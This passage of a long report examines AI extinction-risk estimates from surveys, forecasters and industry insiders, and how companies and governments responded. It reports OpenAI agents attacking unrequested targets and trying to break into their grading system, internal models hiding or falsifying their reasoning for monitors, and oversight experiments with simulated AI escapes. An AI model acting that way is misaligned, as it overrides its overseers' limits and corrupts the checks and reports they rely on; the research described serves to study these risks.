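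Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, instead of asking for probabilities. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) concludes that most were not preoccupied with extinction. But a researcher could worry most about something else and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Favoring a slowdown doesn't imply any particular estimate of the risk either.

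In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, because the models had probably learned from published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks several chatbots could therefore get the impression of a consensus that human researchers have never reached.

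### Specialists and trained forecasters

Some of the most recent figures come from a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. With today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. The median expert gave these probabilities:

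| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thought these two futures equally likely and accepted both medians would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent. Much of the disagreement about the overall risk could therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

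In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The organizers counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. For an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

In 2026 the superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, higher than the experts' 62 percent. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether a disaster could become global. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules in time.

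It is hard to say which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody has tested them over decades. The experts know more about AI, but 42 percent of those in the 2022 tournament had attended meetings of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. When the institute brought together 22 people from the two camps to discuss the risk, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

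Ordinary people's answers depend heavily on how the question is phrased. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament changed the wording, the median public estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5 percent to one in 15 million.

A looser definition of catastrophe also produces higher numbers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. They rated the risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds in late 2025. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or severe intangible harm to civilization, so a large enough financial loss would count even if nobody died.

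### Percentages from inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", Fortune (2026) reported. Other insiders have given numbers too. The following come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026):

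| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, if governments and companies neither regulate AI nor slow down together |

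A percentage without a period says little about how urgent the danger is. If a total risk *P* is spread evenly over *T* years, the risk in each year is:

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year. The expert panel's 10 percent by 2100, if progress is rapid, is about 0.14 percent a year, and it covers a catastrophe that most people might survive. Williams's figure is about 33 percent a year. Nobody claims that the risk is that even, but the calculation shows how different two estimates of "10 percent" can be.

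These percentages are personal judgments. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent but told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Axios explains that inside an AI company, people may say "10 percent" to mean that they are very uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders are more likely to hear it as a measured failure rate, as they would if an aircraft maker said that one in ten of its planes would crash.

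The numbers also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that p(doom) sounds scientific but is not based on data. She quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly, then restates it as a 10 percent chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens the period from a decade to about four years.

### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to divide the path to disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known model of this kind in 2021, covering the years to 2070. The first column of numbers gives his estimates, and the other columns show altered values for illustration.

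| Step | Carlsmith | Each 10 points lower | Each 10 points higher | First two certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and pursues goals becomes feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great harm | 65% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
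| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% | 9.9% |

Few people could justify choosing 40 percent over 50 percent, or the reverse, for any of these steps. Yet lowering every step by ten percentage points reduces the result from 5.1 to 1.6 percent, and raising every step by ten points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, increases it to 12.7 percent. The last column is relevant to 2026 because AI has advanced so quickly that many people would now call the first two steps nearly certain. They could arrive at 10 percent without having become more pessimistic about controlling AI. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022.

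Dividing a scenario into more steps can also lower the estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to only 35 percent. A model of one path also leaves out the risk from all the others. Carlsmith's model, for example, does not count a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used a model of this type to get a best estimate of about 1.6 percent, but argued that a single average is misleading when the inputs are so uncertain. If one analyst gives each of four steps a 90 percent chance and another gives each 10 percent, their results are 66 percent and 0.01 percent, which average 33 percent. Averaging their inputs first gives each step 50 percent and a result of 6 percent. Neither analyst believes either figure. Bates preferred to show the whole range of results, and concluded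 that the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent.

### Three in a million

Some people who want better estimates point to a calculation from the Second World War. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned the physicist Arthur Compton that an atomic bomb would be hot enough to fuse light atoms. According to Nautilus's retelling of Compton's later account, they feared that the reaction might spread through the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and burn up the planet.

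Such a reaction could spread only if fusion heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. Physicists found that the air would lose energy faster. A report on the calculation, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that the scattering of light by electrons would make a chain reaction in air "impossible", even with an enormous bomb. The United States carried out the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945.

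The famous probability appeared 14 years later, in a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Buck, Compton had set a risk threshold, deciding not to proceed if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. She reported that the calculation gave a figure "slightly less".

There are good reasons to doubt the three-in-a-million figure. The physicists compared energy gained with energy lost, which shows whether a fire can spread but does not give a probability. They could have estimated the chance that they had made a mistake, but no known wartime document contains such an estimate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in an interview reprinted in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that it "never occurred" to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire.

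Later writers disagree about the number. *Scientific American* gives Compton's odds as one in three million, one-ninth of Buck's figure. A 2025 paper that named a measure of AI risk after Compton gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal.

### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. One of its four authors, Max Tegmark, is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of an institute that campaigned for a pause in AI development. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark called on companies to calculate the constant before releasing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "It's not enough to say 'we feel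 good about it'," he said. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

According to the newspaper, Tegmark calculated a 90 percent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper does not calculate a Compton constant for superintelligence and leaves that to future work. Its experiments address the narrower question of whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one.

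Engels and colleagues set AI models against each other in four games. In one, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and another had to find it. In a second, a model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another tried to stop it, and a third told the story and decided who had won. From the results, the researchers gave each model ratings like those of chess players. If the supervisor has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the supervisor wins with probability:

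1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9 percent.

The researchers then considered a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which in turn supervises the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the opponent starts 400 points ahead, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time. Splitting it into two steps with 200-point deficits lowers the chance of success to 6 percent, because each step succeeds only 24 percent of the time. If the game favors supervisors enough to make a single step an even contest, two steps can raise the chance of success from 50 to 58 percent.

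With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, they estimated the following:

| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden identities | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Tegmark's 90 percent matches the last two rows, which are probably where it came from. Treating those figures as the chance of losing control of superintelligence means assuming that it will be about 400 points ahead of its supervisor, that it will try to escape, that companies will have no other defenses, and that real supervision resembles the games. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If a superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of trying to escape, a 90 percent failure rate would mean a 9 percent risk. But the gap could also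 be much larger than 400 points, which would lower the estimated success rates further.

In the debates, a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. In the simulated escapes, stronger models were not much better at escaping than weaker ones, which suggests that the high failure rate is due in large part to the game's design. The researchers acknowledge that the games are simplified and that a simulated escape is very different from a real one.

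They also point out that companies might have to take the same risk repeatedly. If each attempt at supervision has a probability *p* of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control after *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10 percent per attempt, that chance falls below half after seven attempts. At Buck's three in a million, it would take about 231,000 attempts.

### Can the numbers guide policy?

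In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There are no past cases of human extinction by AI, and no comparable theory for predicting it. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing this judgment as a number makes speculation look like measurement.

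Good forecasters can normally earn trust through their record, but this hardly works for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.1 percent. Even if none of them happened, it would take about 300 such questions before the results counted strongly against the first forecaster, and there will never be 300 separate chances to observe human extinction. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that the deaths AI has caused so far don't help, because a trend drawn from them would describe today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

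Defenders of forecasting reply that nobody can show the risk is negligible any more than they can show it is 10 percent, so a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate. Stating a number at least lets others see that estimate and challenge it. Forecasters can also build a track record on shorter-term questions, such as how quickly AI will improve.

Those replies justify asking for estimates but do not make them accurate. How much accuracy matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution is justified whenever the risk of extinction exceeds 0.1 percent. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 would both support it, despite the eightfold gap between their estimates. If it were justified only above 1 percent, they would disagree, and nobody could show which group was right. The figures are therefore most useful for deciding on modest precautions and least useful for drastic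 ones, such as halting AI development.

Multiplying an uncertain probability by the world's population can hide this problem. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that reducing the risk by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives on average. That figure is right if the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 to 9.9 percent, but nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to know whether a research project has achieved such a reduction.

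### What companies have to estimate

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks mostly do not put a number on the risk of catastrophe. The versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025 relied mainly on capability thresholds. Staff tested whether a model could do something dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the company promised stronger safeguards if it could. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

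A capability test covers only part of what a risk estimate needs. If *N* groups try to make a weapon each year, AI raises each group's chance of success from *p₀* to *p₁*, and a successful attack kills *D* people, the expected number of additional deaths is:

*N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *D*

With ten groups, an increase from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and 100,000 deaths per attack, the result is 4,000 additional expected deaths a year. The tests provide evidence about *p₁* − *p₀*, but a company has little way of knowing *N*. Forecasters can try to estimate the overall risk instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts expected this risk to rise substantially if AI models passed certain tests,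 which links the forecast to a result that a company can observe.

Older industries have numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core, and an aircraft fatality rate below one in 100,000 hours. Hubinger's estimate of about 1 percent a year is a hundred times the reactor limit and concerns a far worse outcome. But reactor engineers can test pumps and valves and count how often they fail, whereas AI companies have no similar data on loss of control.

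The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an estimate. Companies that sign this voluntary code agree to assess the probability and severity of several large-scale risks, including loss of control. They must also define risk levels in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. But they may express their estimates in words, such as "unlikely" or "moderate", so they can follow the code without giving a numerical probability of catastrophe.

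## What AI companies and governments did once the numbers were known

Only a few officials saw the nuclear estimates, and most of those officials could not change the war plan. The estimates of AI catastrophe are public, and some come from people who run the companies that build AI. The best evidence that these estimates influence decisions would be a company or government that cited a probability when it held something back, or changed its plans after hearing one.

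### Why worried leaders keep building

Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent, still runs one of the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Someone who believes this can treat a 25 percent risk as a reason to work on safety without concluding that they should stop building AI.

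He gives three reasons for not pausing. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". But he sets no risk threshold, such as a probability or test result that would change his mind.

Amodei also argues that a careful company improves its competitors, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

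A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, used numbers to make a similar case. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going right when Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and only 60 percent when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic.

The argument needs one more quantity, the extra risk that comes from having another company in the race. Let *s* be the chance that the careful company gets there first, *c* the risk if it does, *r* the risk if a rival does, and *x* the risk added for everyone because the race is faster. Staying in the race lowers the total risk only if:

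*s* × (*r* − *c*) > *x*

With the commenter's figures and an even chance that Anthropic gets there first, the left side is 0.5 × (40 − 20), or 10 percentage points. Anthropic would reduce the danger on balance if its presence added less than that.

Critics dispute both sides of the inequality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which would make *x* large. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", which would make the gap between *r* and *c* small. Nobody has measured *x*, *r* or *c*.

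The formula does not include the overall level of risk, so the answer would be the same if the risk were 80 percent with Anthropic in the lead and 100 percent with a rival in the lead, or 20 and 40 percent. A leader who reasons this way can hear a much higher estimate and continue, and so can every other leader who thinks their own company is the careful one. In 1961, Kaysen defended his plan for a small first strike in a similar way, by comparing it with SIOP-62 rather than with no attack.

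In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their statement refers to "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond human control but gives no percentage.

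Executives can also decline to give a number. In October 2026, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of leading AI companies about the chances that their products would kill everyone. *'I don't know'* (Clark, 2026) takes its headline from what the companies told the council. *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs* (Edwards, 2026) accuses them in its headline of evading safety questions by talking about diseases. "I don't know" may have been an honest answer, given how little evidence supports any of the estimates, but it was an odd one from companies that were asking the public to trust their judgment about the risk.

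### A model withheld for what it could do

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's abilities and safety tests, that the decision was "largely due to these capabilities". It offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive use only, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

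Anthropic did not cite a probability of catastrophe. Its overall conclusion was that catastrophic risks "remain low", and it reached similar judgments on four particular dangers:

| Danger | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low even after a general release, with substantial uncertainty |
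| A model acting against people's intentions | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| AI speeding up AI research | Below the company's threshold of two years' progress in one |

Anthropic's main worry about releasing the model was that criminals would use it for ordinary cyberattacks, and none of the four is an attack of this kind. So the company could rate catastrophic risk as low and still withhold the model. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had written for such decisions, did not require the restriction.

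Early signs in training suggested that the model had very strong abilities, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour safety review before letting its own staff use a model widely. The review was meant to reduce the chance that the model would damage the company's systems.

Anthropic did restrict access, and in doing so gave up customers who would have paid for it. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, thought the security risks were credible and the extra time "a reasonable trade-off". But Anthropic always meant the restriction to be temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an update on the partner program, Anthropic said it was working as quickly as it could toward general access, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards. According to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens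 powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), a model of the same class became publicly available, with some safeguards, in June, about two months after the restriction began.

### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, although the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) could suggest otherwise. The company had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

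He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to alignment and related projects.

The stated reason was therefore that the company's precautions fell short of its own standard. That standard presumably reflects some judgment of risk, but Amodei did not say that the probability of disaster had passed a limit.

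His earlier essays help explain why he acted in 2026. In January, he warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) and complained that some people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the system that was grading their work.

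The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was equally hard to control might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this estimate of harm and timing on an event that other people could investigate, and he gave no probability for it.

He had also opposed a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models had become capable enough for researchers to study those dangers.

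A commenter on StanislavKrym's post recalls that Amodei has repeatedly put the risk at 15 to 25 percent. If that is right, his estimate stayed in roughly the same range while his policy changed, so the faster progress and the OpenAI incident are better explanations for the change. Another commenter wondered whether the delay was only a normal gap between training runs, presented as caution. That would make it harder to explain why 100 people were moved, but it remains possible.

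Six days before the announcement, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates and said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

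OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining. That delay predates the article, so the article did not cause it, although the same fears inside the company may have contributed. The employees, like Amodei, were reacting to how the models behaved, and in the published account they don't argue from a percentage.

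### What the delay was worth

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay, so most of the progress would still happen.

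The group expected more from a second measure, a wait between training a model and using it to improve later ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model, and Amodei proposed that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the same group's model, so it is not an independent check on the group's expectations.

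| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
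| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A repeated wait gains more time than a single delay because it applies to each generation of models. If six more generations separated today's AI from a dangerous level, and all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because, in their model, researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly less capable.

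Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that this is a lot for Anthropic to give up, but a company can lose much of its lead while delaying the technology by no more than a few days. He had written in September that slowing down would greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two". If a year of delay lowered the risk by five percentage points, and every day counted equally, three days would lower it by about 0.04 points.

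The model omits the better security and the transferred staff, which could be worth more than the days. The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds the offer far too small. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he should have written 85.

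Lifland's group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Research would resume only if the talks failed and Chinese leaders seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is and what China would do, and a more precise estimate of the current risk would not settle either question.

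### Statements, laws and an accord

Governments began to respond publicly in 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

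The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech that October, a few days before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The quotation is unusually direct evidence that a warning reached a leader and influenced how he argued for a policy. In the same speech, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over the risk. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they set no limits on its development.

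The summit's most lasting result was an institute that Britain created to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute. It depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Kelly (2026) says in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had no part in testing that model before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model.

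American states went further and passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

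The law does not set a minimum probability for such an event or forbid a company to take the risk. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, including how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, which matters if the strongest models are never released.

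The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used a higher threshold. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

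These thresholds are far below the death tolls that forecasters have been asked about. An event that killed 10 percent of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as California's minimum of roughly 50. Superforecasters and AI experts disagree sharply about extinction, but both groups think a disaster near California's threshold is more likely than not by 2050. With a threshold this low, legislators could justify a reporting law without deciding which group was right about extinction.

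SB 53 opens with findings that mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but give no probability for any of them. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and what they could do, and had asked a group of experts for advice. The experts argued in their report that inaction would be extremely harmful if those who feared the most extreme risks were right, though they were uncertain whether those fears were correct. Because this argument rests on possible harm, it can support a modest law without an agreed estimate of the probability.

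The federal government acted later and relied on voluntary commitments. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to act. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines cover procedures and do not set a maximum acceptable risk.

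Several events could have led to the accord. The employees published their request in July, and the OpenAI incident followed that summer. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's extinction estimate drew wide attention. At the time of the accord, the midterm elections were five weeks away. Rivalry with China could be a reason to avoid binding limits, but the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The percentages may have helped bring about the accord, but the order of events is equally consistent with the incident or the election having been enough without them.

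Amodei's proposal for federal legislation also sets no numerical limit against which officials could check a company's risk estimate. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and wants the government to be able to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports that power but expects contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

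### Helpful or ignored?

Some evidence that the numbers have helped comes from the New York City Council, whose speaker asked companies about the chances that their products would kill everyone. The companies had to respond in public. No American legislator could have questioned General Power about SIOP-62 in the same way. The estimates have also made it respectable for employees and executives to discuss extinction openly, and politicians who want a safety law can cite the industry's own warnings.

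A high estimate can also make a person respond more strongly to an incident. Suppose that an event like the one involving OpenAI's agents is three times as likely if AI development is heading for disaster as it is otherwise. Someone who began with a 25 percent estimate should raise it to 50 percent:

(3 × 0.25) / (3 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5

Someone who began at 0.1 percent should end at only about 0.3 percent. Amodei may have taken the incident so seriously partly because he already thought disaster was a real possibility. In that case, both his estimate and the incident contributed to his decision. But he does not describe his decision this way, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely both to give high estimates and to favor caution.

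There is a case that companies and governments have ignored the numbers. No leading company has stopped developing more capable AI because its chief executive thinks there is a substantial chance of catastrophe. Neither the state laws nor the accord sets a maximum probability of disaster. Anthropic's clearest restriction ended after about two months, and delaying its training run gains perhaps three days. Someone who took a 25 percent chance of disaster literally, and believed that delay would reduce it, would expect much more than that.

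Amodei would answer that he takes the danger seriously and that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies. That reply is coherent, but it means his estimate doesn't determine what his company does. When Anthropic explained why it held back, it cited a model's hacking ability in April and inadequate precautions in November.

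## Why estimates moved some decisions and not others

A leader who heard a terrible estimate could respond only through the decisions open to him, and these varied a great deal.

| Estimate | Who saw it | Decision open to them | What changed | Evidence that the estimate mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 evaluation | Eisenhower and the National Security Council | Choice of targets | A new study, but almost no change in expected deaths | Good for the study only |
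| Joint Chiefs' 1961 reply, as Ellsberg recalls it | White House staff, presumably Kennedy | Revision of SIOP-62 | Nothing traceable to it | None known |
| July 1961 evaluation | Kennedy | Nuclear war over Berlin | He negotiated | Weak, since he had other reasons |
| 50 million American deaths, 1962 | Kennedy | Buying a first-strike force | He did not buy it | Fairly good, though McNamara had decided earlier |
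| SIOP briefings and studies, 1969–1974 | Nixon and Kissinger | Size of attacks | Smaller options, but only about 2 percent fewer expected Soviet deaths | Good for the options |
| Soviet exercise, 1972 | Brezhnev | Soviet plans and forces | The General Staff buried the results | One inconsistent witness |
| Soviet fallout studies | General Staff | Height of explosions | Fewer ground bursts | One witness |
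| Briefing in the early 1980s | Castro | His advice to Moscow | He reportedly softened it | One witness |
| Revised limited-war estimate, 1975 | US senators | Budget and law | Nothing visible | None |
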